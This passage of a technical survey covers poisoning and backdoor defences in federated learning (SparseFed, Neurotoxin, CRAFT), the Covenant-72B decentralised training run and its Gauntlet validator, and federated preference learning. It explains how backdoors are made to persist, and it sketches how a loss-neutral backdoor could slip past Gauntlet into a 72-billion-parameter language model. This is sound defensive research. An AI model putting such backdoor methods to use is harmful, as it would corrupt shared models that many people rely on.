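The largest simulation used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters from about 3,500 people. Panda and colleagues divided it among 35,000 simulated devices, of which 1,000 were hostile. Each device took part once, and 35 took part per round, so each round included one attacker on average. The attackers wanted the model to read every 7 as a 1. They succeeded on 100% of the sevens when the server only clipped updates, but on only 2.86% with SparseFed.

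The table gives the attackers' success rates on all four image datasets. Every defence also used clipping, and all attackers in a round sent the same update.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.86% |

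The exact figures are uncertain, because a second table in the paper appears to describe the same CIFAR-10 test, with 10,000 devices and 200 attackers, but gives attack success rates of 25.6% against SparseFed and 92.6% against Bulyan. SparseFed is the best defence in both tables.

SparseFed also lowers accuracy by more than the 1% that Panda and colleagues give as the maximum. On CIFAR-10 without attackers, undefended training reached 90.0% and clipping alone reached 88.0%. SparseFed reached 87.0% with $k$ = 50,000, 83.2% with 5,000 and 79.8% with 1,000. The main text gives $k$ = 1,000 for the attack tests and the appendix mostly gives 5,000, so SparseFed probably lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points in the runs where it worked well against attacks. For FEMNIST, they report no test accuracy with SparseFed, only 82% for the undefended model without attackers.

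They also told the attackers in advance which coordinates the server would update, but this barely helped. This suggests that the attackers' main difficulty was the limit on the length of their updates.

The weak results of the older rules partly reflect an extreme division of the data. In the CIFAR-10 test, each device had five images of a single class, and the median and Krum did no better than guessing even without attackers. When the data is divided less extremely, a median can stop a backdoor without any compression. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile. Each client's data leaned toward certain digits but included others. The attackers enlarged their updates to plant a backdoor, which worked 70% of the time with plain averaging and 2% with either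 a median or a trimmed mean.

### Backdoors that honest clients don't overwrite

Panda and colleagues mostly let the attackers stay until the end of training. Real attackers may control a device only briefly, and a backdoor usually fades after they leave because honest updates overwrite the parameters it depends on. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to make the backdoor last longer. Ashwinee Panda and Prateek Mittal worked on both SparseFed and *Neurotoxin*.

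Neurotoxin relies on the same fact as top-k, that most of an update's squared norm lies in a few coordinates. The attacker avoids the parameters that honest clients change most and builds the backdoor from the others, so later honest updates damage it less. Avoiding parameters also makes the backdoor harder to build, so it fades sooner if the attacker avoids too many.

In the main test, a small language model learned to predict the next word in Reddit comments from 8,000 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One hostile client took part in 40 rounds and trained the model to complete certain phrases with insults. The server clipped all updates as tightly as it could without harming normal training. After the attacker left, accuracy on this backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds with Neurotoxin and 11 without it. When the attacker took part in 80 rounds, the backdoor lasted 197 rounds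 with Neurotoxin and 44 without it. The model's ordinary accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how sensitive the backdoor was to small parameter changes. On CIFAR-10, they measured the sharpness of the attacker's loss by the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. With Neurotoxin, this eigenvalue fell from 899 to 210, and the backdoor lasted 405 rounds instead of 116. So the backdoor was less sensitive to parameter changes, in addition to being in parameters that other clients' updates change less.

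Neurotoxin added little against GPT-2 and a classifier of film reviews because both were already easy to backdoor. Backdoors also survived better in GPT-2 than in the small language model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to GPT-2's greater capacity. However, timing may also have contributed, since the attack on GPT-2 began at the start of federated training, while the attack on the small model began after 2,000 rounds.

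The Neurotoxin paper reports a test of the attack against SparseFed on the Reddit task. SparseFed weakened the attack but did not stop it, and Neurotoxin's backdoor still lasted longer than the ordinary one. The paper gives only curves for this test, without a count of rounds. SparseFed applies the largest coordinates, which Neurotoxin avoids, so the attack's survival is surprising at first. It probably survives because the attacker's changes build up in the server's memory until they enter the model, and honest clients then have little reason to reverse them.

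Panda and colleagues' Reddit test is consistent with this. The attacker planted an ordinary backdoor in a single round near the end of training. The backdoor took hold slightly faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone, but it disappeared faster too.

If clients themselves send only their largest coordinates, honest updates change even fewer parameters in each round. Backdoors in the other parameters could then last longer, especially without error feedback, but neither paper tested this.

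Neurotoxin and clipping both look less effective in a later benchmark. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets. Averaged over all defences, Neurotoxin's backdoor worked 52.2% of the time on handwritten digits and 25.5% on CIFAR-10. BadNets, which adds a visible trigger to some training images and changes their labels, reached 73.3% and 74.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to Neurotoxin's extra settings, which must be tuned for each dataset. On the digits, clipping reduced the average success rate of the backdoor and label-changing attacks only from 76.7% to 75.6%, while FLTrust, which compares clients' updates with one computed on the server's own clean data, reduced it to 18.8%.

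The benchmark doesn't settle the disagreement between SparseFed and Neurotoxin, because SparseFed is not among the 17 defences. It also measures how often a backdoor works, whereas Neurotoxin is designed to keep the backdoor working after the attacker has left.

### Compression error as a warning sign

A server can also compress updates to inspect them. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, propose CRAFT, which measures how a compressor distorts each update and reduces the influence of clients whose updates are distorted unusually. CRAFT targets attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy.

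CRAFT uses SZ2, a compressor designed for scientific data. SZ2 predicts values from the patterns in the data and stores rounded corrections, so its error and the size of its output depend on how regular the data are. Clients already send their updates in this format to save bandwidth. The server decompresses them and then runs its own test:

1. For each coordinate, it subtracts the median over all clients and divides by the typical distance from that median. This puts all coordinates on the same scale.
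2. It compresses and decompresses each scaled update $u$ with SZ2, which gives a distorted copy $\bar u$.
3. It calculates five statistics from $u$ and $\bar u$ and puts these on a common scale too.
4. It gives each client a weight based on how far its statistics lie from those of the majority.
5. It takes the weighted median of the updates it originally received, so the second round of compression doesn't add any error to the model.

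The five statistics are:

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Relative distortion | Length of the error $u-\bar u$ divided by the length of $u$ |
| Cosine similarity | How closely the directions of $u$ and $\bar u$ agree |
| Mean squared error | Average squared error per coordinate |
| Sparsity change | Change in the share of coordinates close to zero |
| Compression ratio | Original size divided by compressed size |

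Since the server calculates all five itself, clients can't submit false values.

Top-k would reveal much less. The squares of relative distortion and cosine similarity always add up to 1 under top-k, so each statistic determines the other. For the update (4, 2, 1, 1), top-1 leaves out 6/22 of the squared norm, which is the squared relative distortion, and keeps 16/22, which is the squared cosine similarity. The compression ratio is also almost the same for every client, since each sends $k$ coordinates.

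Some attacks are clearly detectable with SZ2. A Little Is Enough shifts each coordinate in proportion to the spread of the honest updates, so the scaling in step 1 should make the hostile update's coordinates nearly equal, while an honest update's coordinates still look like noise. In the test of this attack, the change in sparsity separated hostile updates from honest ones most strongly. Mean squared error was more informative against Fall of Empires.

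Shome and Eiers did not compare their five statistics with simpler ones calculated directly from the scaled updates. Some of the separation may therefore come from the scaling, so it is unclear how much the compressor adds.

To assign the weights, the server treats each client's five statistics as a point. It finds the client that needs the smallest radius, $r^*$, to include more than half of all clients, and uses that client's point as the centre. A client at distance $D$ from the centre gets the weight

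$$a = \frac{1}{1+(2D/r^*)^4}$$

This gives a weight of 1 at the centre, 0.5 at half the radius, 0.06 at the edge and 0.004 at twice the radius. The server does not need to know how many clients are hostile, but the rule assumes that most are honest. It can also remove most of the weight from some honest clients. With 25 clients, the radius includes 13, so if 16 clients are honest, at least three of them lie outside it and lose over 94% of their weight.

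Shome and Eiers tested six attacks on three datasets, with 9 of 25 clients hostile and the data evenly mixed. Purchase, the only dataset without images, consists of customers' shopping records. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others. The table gives the final accuracy averaged over the six attacks, calculated from their results.

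| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20.9% | 41.6% | 24.6% |
| Median | 19.6% | 74.7% | 40.5% |
| Krum | 34.3% | 59.2% | 37.7% |
| DnC | 55.9% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
| CRAFT | 57.0% | 86.0% | 81.9% |

CRAFT also combines the updates with a median, so its lead over the plain median shows how much the weights help. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates furthest along it. DnC had the highest accuracy in 8 of the 18 combinations, one more than CRAFT, but fell up to 3.7 points behind the best method in others. It also requires an estimate of the number of attackers.

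CRAFT adds no traffic to a system that already uses SZ2, but it increased the server's processing time per round on CIFAR-10 from 0.40 to 1.35 seconds. Like the median and Krum, it can't run under ordinary secure aggregation.

The method depends on honest clients having similar data. When Shome and Eiers made the data more uneven, the gap between honest and hostile statistics narrowed under one attack, and the attackers' share of the total weight rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below their 36% share of the clients. The attackers' low weight doesn't show whether honest clients with unusual data also lost weight.

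The test against an attacker who knows about CRAFT was limited because the attacker could adjust only the strength of the Fall of Empires attack. The attacker chose the strength that did the most damage after weighting. This made little difference on two datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST it reduced accuracy further, and the attackers' weight occasionally jumped. A more capable attacker could adjust the whole update until its five statistics looked normal, which seems feasible with thousands or millions of coordinates. Shome and Eiers also exclude backdoors, so they did not test CRAFT against an attack like Neurotoxin.

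### When compression helps against attackers

None of these experiments shows that ordinary compression by clients removes hostile updates. An attacker chooses the contents of its own message and can use the coordinates it is allowed to send for the attack. The protection came from steps the server controlled. In SparseFed, top-k had no effect without a limit on each update's length, and CRAFT used a second compression only to calculate weights.

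The results are consistent if a defense's success depends on how hostile updates relate to honest ones. Top-k works against an attack whose changes must exceed strong honest changes to rank among the $k$ largest coordinates. It offers less protection for parameters that honest clients mostly leave unchanged, which are the ones Neurotoxin uses. CRAFT relies on honest updates resembling one another, so that a hostile one stands out.

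The same filters may suppress updates from honest clients with rare data. These updates can be small in the average, fall on coordinates that few other clients use, or produce unusual statistics. SparseFed would then delay them, and CRAFT would give them little weight. This is an inference, because the experiments measured overall accuracy and attack success but not accuracy for small groups of honest clients. Anyone who adopts either method would need to test that separately, since high average accuracy can hide poor results for these groups.

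## Covenant-72B, a language model trained on compressed updates from unvetted contributors

Most experiments on hostile clients use small models and simulated attackers. Covenant-72B, by contrast, is a language model with 72 billion parameters that anyone with suitable hardware could help train without approval. The company Covenant AI organised the training on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Contributors sent compressed updates over the internet and earned the cryptocurrency of Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for supplying computing power. A method called SparseLoCo compressed the updates, and a system called Gauntlet selected whose updates to use.

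### The SparseLoCo update

SparseLoCo adds top-k sparsification with error feedback to DiLoCo. After $H$ local steps from the shared model $x^{(t)}$, client $i$ has the model $x_i^{(t,H)}$ and computes

$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = x^{(t)} - x_i^{(t,H)}$$

$$\hat\Delta_i^{(t)} = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta e_i^{(t)} + \Delta_i^{(t)})\big)$$

$$e_i^{(t+1)} = \beta e_i^{(t)} + \Delta_i^{(t)} - \hat\Delta_i^{(t)}$$

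where $e_i$ holds the stored errors, $\beta$ makes old errors fade, and $Q$ rounds the values that top-k keeps. The update has the opposite sign to the one in federated averaging, so the clients subtract the average of the $\hat\Delta_i$, multiplied by a learning rate $\alpha$, from the shared model.

In the Covenant run, $H$ was 30 and $\beta$ was 0.95. Clients divided the model into blocks of 4,096 coordinates, kept the 64 largest in each block and rounded them to 2 bits. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 1 until the loss stopped improving late in training, when the developers lowered it to 0.65.

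With $\beta = 0.95$, stored errors lose 5% of their size each round. If a coordinate's update is always $v$ and the client doesn't send it, the stored sum approaches $v/(1-0.95) = 20v$. If $20v$ is still too small to send, the client never sends that coordinate, whereas with ordinary error feedback it eventually would.

SparseLoCo uses the fading error memory in place of the momentum that DiLoCo normally applies to the average update. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) found that combining DiLoCo's momentum with top-k gave poor results. A fading error memory is itself a kind of momentum because it accumulates past updates, except that the client removes the largest entries after sending them. The table shows the paper's results for a model with 512 million parameters and eight clients, with 15 local steps per round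 in the last three rows.

| Method | Coordinates sent | Size of one update | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging at every step | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 100% | 512 MB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 2-bit | 3.12% | 17.2 MB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 2-bit | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 2.79 |

The better SparseLoCo setting almost matched training that communicated at every step. Covenant-72B's clients sent 1.56% of coordinates, between the two settings in the table, but the run used twice as many local steps and up to 20 clients. The model was also 36 times the size of the largest one in these experiments. There was no uncompressed run at 72 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much performance was lost to compression at that size.

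### 146-fold compression and the time it saves

An uncompressed block has 4,096 values of 32 bits each, or 131,072 bits. A compressed block has 64 values of 2 bits each, plus 12 bits for each value's position, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. The total is 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer. Positions take up six sevenths of the message. An ideal code would need only 7.36 bits per position, which would raise the ratio to about 219, but Lidin and colleagues found that such codes took too much computation.

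Compression reduces an update to the whole model from 291 GB to about 2 GB. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet by approved contributors, reached about 82%. It had only 10 billion parameters and synchronised every 100 steps, compared with every 30 for Covenant-72B, but its clients sent every coordinate at 8 bits, and each synchronisation took 8.3 minutes.

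The reported 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the paper's link speeds, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes 145 seconds and downloading the updates of 19 other clients takes about ten minutes, which would put utilisation at around 62%. If the speeds were in megabytes per second, the transfers would take 18 and 76 seconds, much closer to the reported figure. The clients therefore probably had connections several times faster than the paper states, though still far slower than data-centre links.

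Each client needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are data-centre chips. Contributors did not need anyone's approval to take part, but few individuals own such hardware.

### How Gauntlet chose the updates

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet and used it in an earlier run to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Clients upload their updates to cloud storage that all participants can read. A program called the validator scores the updates and publishes a list of those to use. Each client then downloads the listed updates and averages them itself, without a central server. Because every client computes the same average, all copies of the model stay identical.

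The main score measures whether an update lowers the loss. The validator takes a small batch of text $D$ and computes

$$s_i(D) = L(x, D) - L(x - c\,\Delta_i, D)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $c$ is a step smaller than the learning rate. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the client scores 0.002. These scores fluctuate so much between rounds that the validator uses only the ranking within each round, from which it maintains a long-term rating like those of chess players.

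A second test catches clients that copy someone else's update instead of training. The validator assigns each client its own portion of the data and compares the client's score on that portion with its score on other text:

$$m_i \leftarrow \gamma m_i + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(s_i(D_{\text{assigned}}) - s_i(D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how slowly the running average $m_i$ changes. An honest client usually improves the model more on the text it has just trained on than on other text, so its $m_i$ becomes positive. A copied update comes from training on another client's text, so it has no advantage on the copier's assigned portion and the copier's $m_i$ stays near zero. The final score is $m_i$ times the long-term rating, so a copier earns almost nothing. In the Covenant run the portions could overlap, which makes copying between clients with the same text harder to detect.

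The validator also quickly checks whether updates arrive on time, have the right format and come from a client whose model is up to date. In the 2025 version, each failure reduced $m_i$ by a quarter, so five failures in a row left 24% of it.

Finally, the system rescales the selected updates relative to their median length before averaging. This prevents a client from dominating the average with a huge update, but doesn't restrict the update's direction. A coordinate-wise median would restrict both, but the updates are so sparse that the median would be zero in almost every coordinate.

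The validator scores only some clients in each round, and in the 1.2-billion-parameter run it scored five. If it did the same for Covenant-72B, it scored each client about once every five rounds on average, and a client with a good record could send a bad update in between. Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that one bad update may get through before the client loses its place, and that the score may not detect some malicious behaviour.

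Gauntlet also depends on the clients having similar data. The validator needs text that represents what the model should learn, which it had here because all clients trained on parts of the same public collection. If the clients were hospitals with private records, the validator would have no such text. A hospital with rare cases might also get a low score because its update barely improves the model on typical patients.

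### Who took part

An average of 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted an average of 16.9, with a maximum of 20. The surplus was deliberate, so that another client could replace one that dropped out. Lidin and colleagues give low quality and suspected copying as reasons for rejection, but they don't report how often each occurred. At least 70 different clients contributed over the whole run. The true number may be higher because the researchers counted network identities, which can change owners.

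Dropouts affected the training schedule but did not stop the run. It began on 12 September 2025 with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a post by the developers. Because participation was lower than planned, the developers extended training and held the local learning rate constant for 13,500 steps before letting it fall further.

### Comparison with other models

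The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. K2 and LLaMA-2 were trained in conventional data centres. Consilience and INTELLECT-1 were trained over the internet with approved contributors.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
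| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 44.8% | 31.1% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 71.8% | 55.8% | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4% | 76.1% | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 43.8% | 35.2% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 70.3% | 63.7% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
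| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3% | 57.0% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B averages 69.6% over the seven tests, compared with 69.3% for K2 and 71.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues admit that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in data, tokenizers, training recipes and number of tokens. For example, Covenant-72B leads on MMLU only because of a short final training phase on better data, more than a quarter of it instructions, which raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Before that phase, it scored lower than both data-centre models.

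Covenant-72B's large lead over INTELLECT-1 is weak evidence that its training method is better, because it also used roughly eight times as much computation, with seven times as many parameters and about as many tokens. However, the scores show that a model trained on heavily compressed updates from unvetted contributors can be about as good as data-centre models of similar size from 2023 and 2024.

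Those models were old by 2026. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a standard model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest completed training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI gives for those internet runs. Covenant-72B's developers call it the largest run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026) disputes this, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025.

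### Backdoors that leave the loss unchanged

Neither Gauntlet paper reports a test with a deliberate attack. The 2025 simulations compared an ordinary client with one that was three rounds behind and one that trained on twice as much data. The late client's rating fell and the productive client's rose, as intended. Lidin and colleagues observed that rescaling updates to equal length greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine clients, but they give no figures. Covenant-72B's benchmark scores show that nobody ruined the model, but not whether anyone tried to or whether someone planted a backdoor.

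A backdoor could pass Gauntlet because the validator measures loss on ordinary text, which almost never contains the attacker's trigger. For a small step $c$, the score is approximately

$$s_i \approx c\,\langle \nabla L(x), \Delta_i\rangle$$

so it depends only on the part of the update that lies along the gradient of the ordinary loss. Suppose an attacker trains honestly on its assigned text and then adds a vector $b$ that is at right angles to this gradient. To this approximation, $b$ doesn't change the score on ordinary text at all. With 72 billion parameters, the attacker has an enormous choice of such vectors and can look for one that changes the model's response to a trigger phrase. The test for copying doesn't help, because the attacker really did train on its portion.

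In practice, $b$ would probably raise the ordinary loss slightly. Rescaling also limits the update's total length, so a larger backdoor leaves less of that length for useful training. But the attacker can make up for a lower score by training on more data, which Gauntlet rewards.

Such a backdoor might not last. Over the run's roughly 6,200 rounds, later updates from honest contributors could overwrite it, unless the attacker kept participating or avoided the parameters that others change most, as in Neurotoxin. Covenant AI itself then fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens, mostly from conversations and instructions, which might also have weakened a backdoor.

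Related experiments show that the threat is realistic. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that fine-tune a language model together by exchanging adapters, small sets of added parameters, without a central server. One attacker made its neighbours' models refuse prompts that contained a secret trigger, with an average success rate of 48 to 63%. With the paper's defence, CHORUS, each participant checks its neighbours' adapters before merging them. This reduced the success rate to at most 2.2% without knowledge of the trigger. The experiments covered only fine-tuning and had no loss-based validator, so the attack and defence results can't be carried over to Covenant-72B.

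### The validator's power and later runs

Gauntlet's contributors need not trust one another, but they all depend on the validator. In the 2025 implementation, the validator with the most Bittensor tokens at stake chose the updates and supplied the official copies of the model. A faulty or dishonest validator could exclude honest clients or admit a hostile one. Other participants could repeat its calculations, since they can all see the updates. But a client that averaged a different set of updates would have a different model and lose its own score. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and suggest that later versions could divide the validator's tasks.

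Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish algorithmic centralisation, where one server synchronises the model, from operational centralisation, where one organisation coordinates the work. Covenant-72B largely avoided algorithmic centralisation because clients did their own averaging, but it remained operationally centralised.

Bittensor, the network that paid the contributors, was another point of control. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects and changing the network on his own (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Steeves responded without addressing the accusations. The dispute was about the network, not Gauntlet's scoring, but a run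 that attracts contributors with payments is vulnerable to anyone who can stop those payments.

Steeves then rebuilt Covenant's part of the network as a contest called Teutonic. Contestants train the current best model further, and validators test each new version on 10,000 samples, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*. The version with the lowest loss becomes the best model. The contest has produced a 10-billion-parameter model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. A backdoor that leaves ordinary loss unchanged would be an even greater problem here, because the winner supplies the entire model instead of one update among about 17.

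Pluralis, another company, checks the contributors' software instead of their updates. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how it trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days with 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Each machine held one of seven consecutive sections of the model. Machines with the same section periodically averaged 5% of their parameters, and only Pluralis' own machines computed the averages. A central service admitted new machines after verifying that they ran unmodified software. Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power, 92% of the total in one snapshot of the dashboard it published during the run.

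The software check is crucial because each machine counts the samples it has processed, and this count sets its weight in the average. Someone who got past the check could overstate the count and gain influence. Splitting the model doesn't rule out backdoors either. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attacker who controls a single middle section of the model during fine-tuning. The attacker first trains a complete backdoored copy of the model offline, then transfers the change to the controlled section step by step while the others train normally.

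## Learning shared preferences from many clients, FedBiscuit and its successors

Covenant-72B's validator could score every update by the loss on the same public text. Human preferences have no such common standard, because two people can compare the same answers, choose differently, and both be right about what they want. When clients train on preferences, the rule for combining their updates therefore also determines whose preferences the model follows.

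### Turning choices into a reward

A preference example consists of a prompt $x$, two responses and a person's choice between them. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that every response has a score $r(x,y)$ and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

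When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores from people's choices. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model $\pi$ then learns to produce responses that maximise

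$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

on average. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the language model from before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the new model is tied to it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. The best possible $\pi$ for a given reward is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

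$$-\log\sigma(h), \qquad h=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Here $h$ is the implicit reward gap between the two responses. At the start of training $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $h$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. The gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-h)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big)$$

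The factor $\sigma(-h)$ is 0.12 when the model favours the chosen response by $h=2$, and 0.88 when it favours the rejected response by the same margin. Other things being equal, a client therefore sends a larger update when the model violates the client's preferences than when it already satisfies them. Sign votes and clipping discard this information about how well the model fits each client.

### FedBis and FedBiscuit

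Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, wanted phones to learn from their owners' choices. An ordinary reward model is demanding for a phone, which has to process both responses and keep the intermediate results for both until it has computed the gradient. They replaced it with a selector, a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and answers only "A" or "B". Their basic method, FedBis, works as follows:

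1. Each client builds a dataset from its user's prompts, with two responses to each prompt and the user's choice.
2. It trains the selector on every pair in both orders, so that the selector can't learn to favour a position.
3. The server averages the clients' selectors, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of rounds.
4. The server generates several responses to prompts of its own, lets the finished selector choose between every two of them, and trains the language model on these choices with DPO.

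Clients never train the final language model, so their preferences reach it only through the selector's choices. Minority preferences can be lost when the server turns those choices into labels. If 70% of clients prefer brief answers, a well-trained selector gives the brief answer a probability of about 70%. But the server labels each pair with the more probable answer, so the brief answer is marked as preferred in every pair. Sampling each label from the selector's probabilities would preserve the split.

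FedBiscuit trains an odd number of selectors instead of one. Each selector first warms up for 50 rounds with randomly chosen clients. After that, the server regularly sends all selectors to all clients, and each client reports how well each selector predicts its held-out data. The server assigns each client to the selector that fits it best, but moves surplus clients to their next-best selector so that group sizes differ by at most one. Each group then trains its own selector. After training, the selectors label each pair of responses by majority vote.

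Wu and colleagues give two reasons for this design. Clients with similar preferences conflict less during training. Several selectors are also harder to exploit than one, which reduces reward hacking, where a language model learns to raise its score without getting better.

The winning response need not be the one most clients favour, although the FedBiscuit paper describes it that way. Suppose nine clients form three groups of three, and each selector follows the majority of its group. Four clients, two in each of two groups, can then outvote the other five. Equal group sizes also limit what a minority can gain. A minority smaller than a group shares its selector with clients who disagree, and one that fills a whole group of three is still outvoted by the other two selectors. FedBiscuit separates conflicting preferences during training, but it gives the language model a single answer.

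The server updates selector $\phi_u$ from the clients $S_u$ that trained it in the current round:

$$\phi_u \leftarrow \Big(1-\sum_{m\in S_u}p_m\Big)\phi_u+\sum_{m\in S_u}p_m\,\phi_u^m$$

where $p_m$ is a client's share of the total weight and $\phi_u^m$ its trained copy. When a message goes missing, that client's weight stays with the old selector instead of passing to the other clients. The bias from unequal delivery remains, because a client that delivers half as often pulls on the selector half as often.

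The formula also implies very small steps. With 200 equally weighted clients, ten per round and three selectors, each selector moves about 1.7% of the way toward its clients' models each round. The 350 rounds after warm-up would add up to roughly six full steps, compared with 50 during warm-up. If the code follows the formula, most of the selectors' learning happened before the server grouped the clients.

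Regrouping requires a lot of communication, even though the selectors share one base model and differ only in small adapters. Sending three adapters to each of 200 clients takes 600 downloads, the same number as in 60 ordinary rounds with ten clients each.

### How well the selectors worked

In the main test, each of 53 clients held one person's judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. Wu and colleagues trained the selectors for 500 rounds with five clients per round. They then had another language model, Auto-J, compare the final model's summaries with human-written ones on 6,553 posts. The table shows how often the model's summary won.

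| Training | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Federated DPO | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBis, 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen selector | 86.7% | 89.6% |
| FedBiscuit, three Qwen selectors | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| FedBis, 2-billion-parameter Gemma selector | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| FedBiscuit, three Gemma selectors | 83.8% | 91.3% |
| FedBis, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA selector | 82.6% | 91.9% |
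| FedBiscuit, three LLaMA selectors | 81.9% | 90.8% |

Federated DPO, in which clients train the language model directly on their own preference pairs, made Gemma much worse and barely changed LLaMA. Wu and colleagues suspect that DPO works poorly on responses unlike the model's own, whereas FedBis trains on responses the model has just written. FedBis also uses prompts held by the server, so the two methods trained on different data.

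One selector did better than three when the selectors were Qwen or LLaMA models, and five did worse than three in every combination. Wu and colleagues explain that the people who judged the summaries had met regularly to agree on standards, so there was little disagreement for groups to capture. The selectors also shared 500 rounds, and with five selectors, warm-up used half of them.

The second test used more varied data. Two hundred clients held questions and answers from 18 areas of Reddit, with preference measured by number of likes. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with GPT-4's and corrected for length. With the best set of server prompts, LLaMA won 5.63% of comparisons with three selectors and 5.25% with one, with uncertainties of about 0.3 points. Gemma did better with one selector, winning 4.58% against 4.03% with three. The evidence that grouping helps when preferences differ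 is therefore weak. Both tests also used a language model as judge and measured overall quality, so neither shows whether clients with unusual preferences got a model that suited them better.

### Giving more weight to badly served groups

Other work treats each country or demographic group as one client and checks how well the model represents each one. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, trained a small network to predict how a group would answer an opinion survey question from a few of its other answers. The groups train the network together with federated averaging, which weights each group by the size of its dataset, so groups with more survey answers have more influence.

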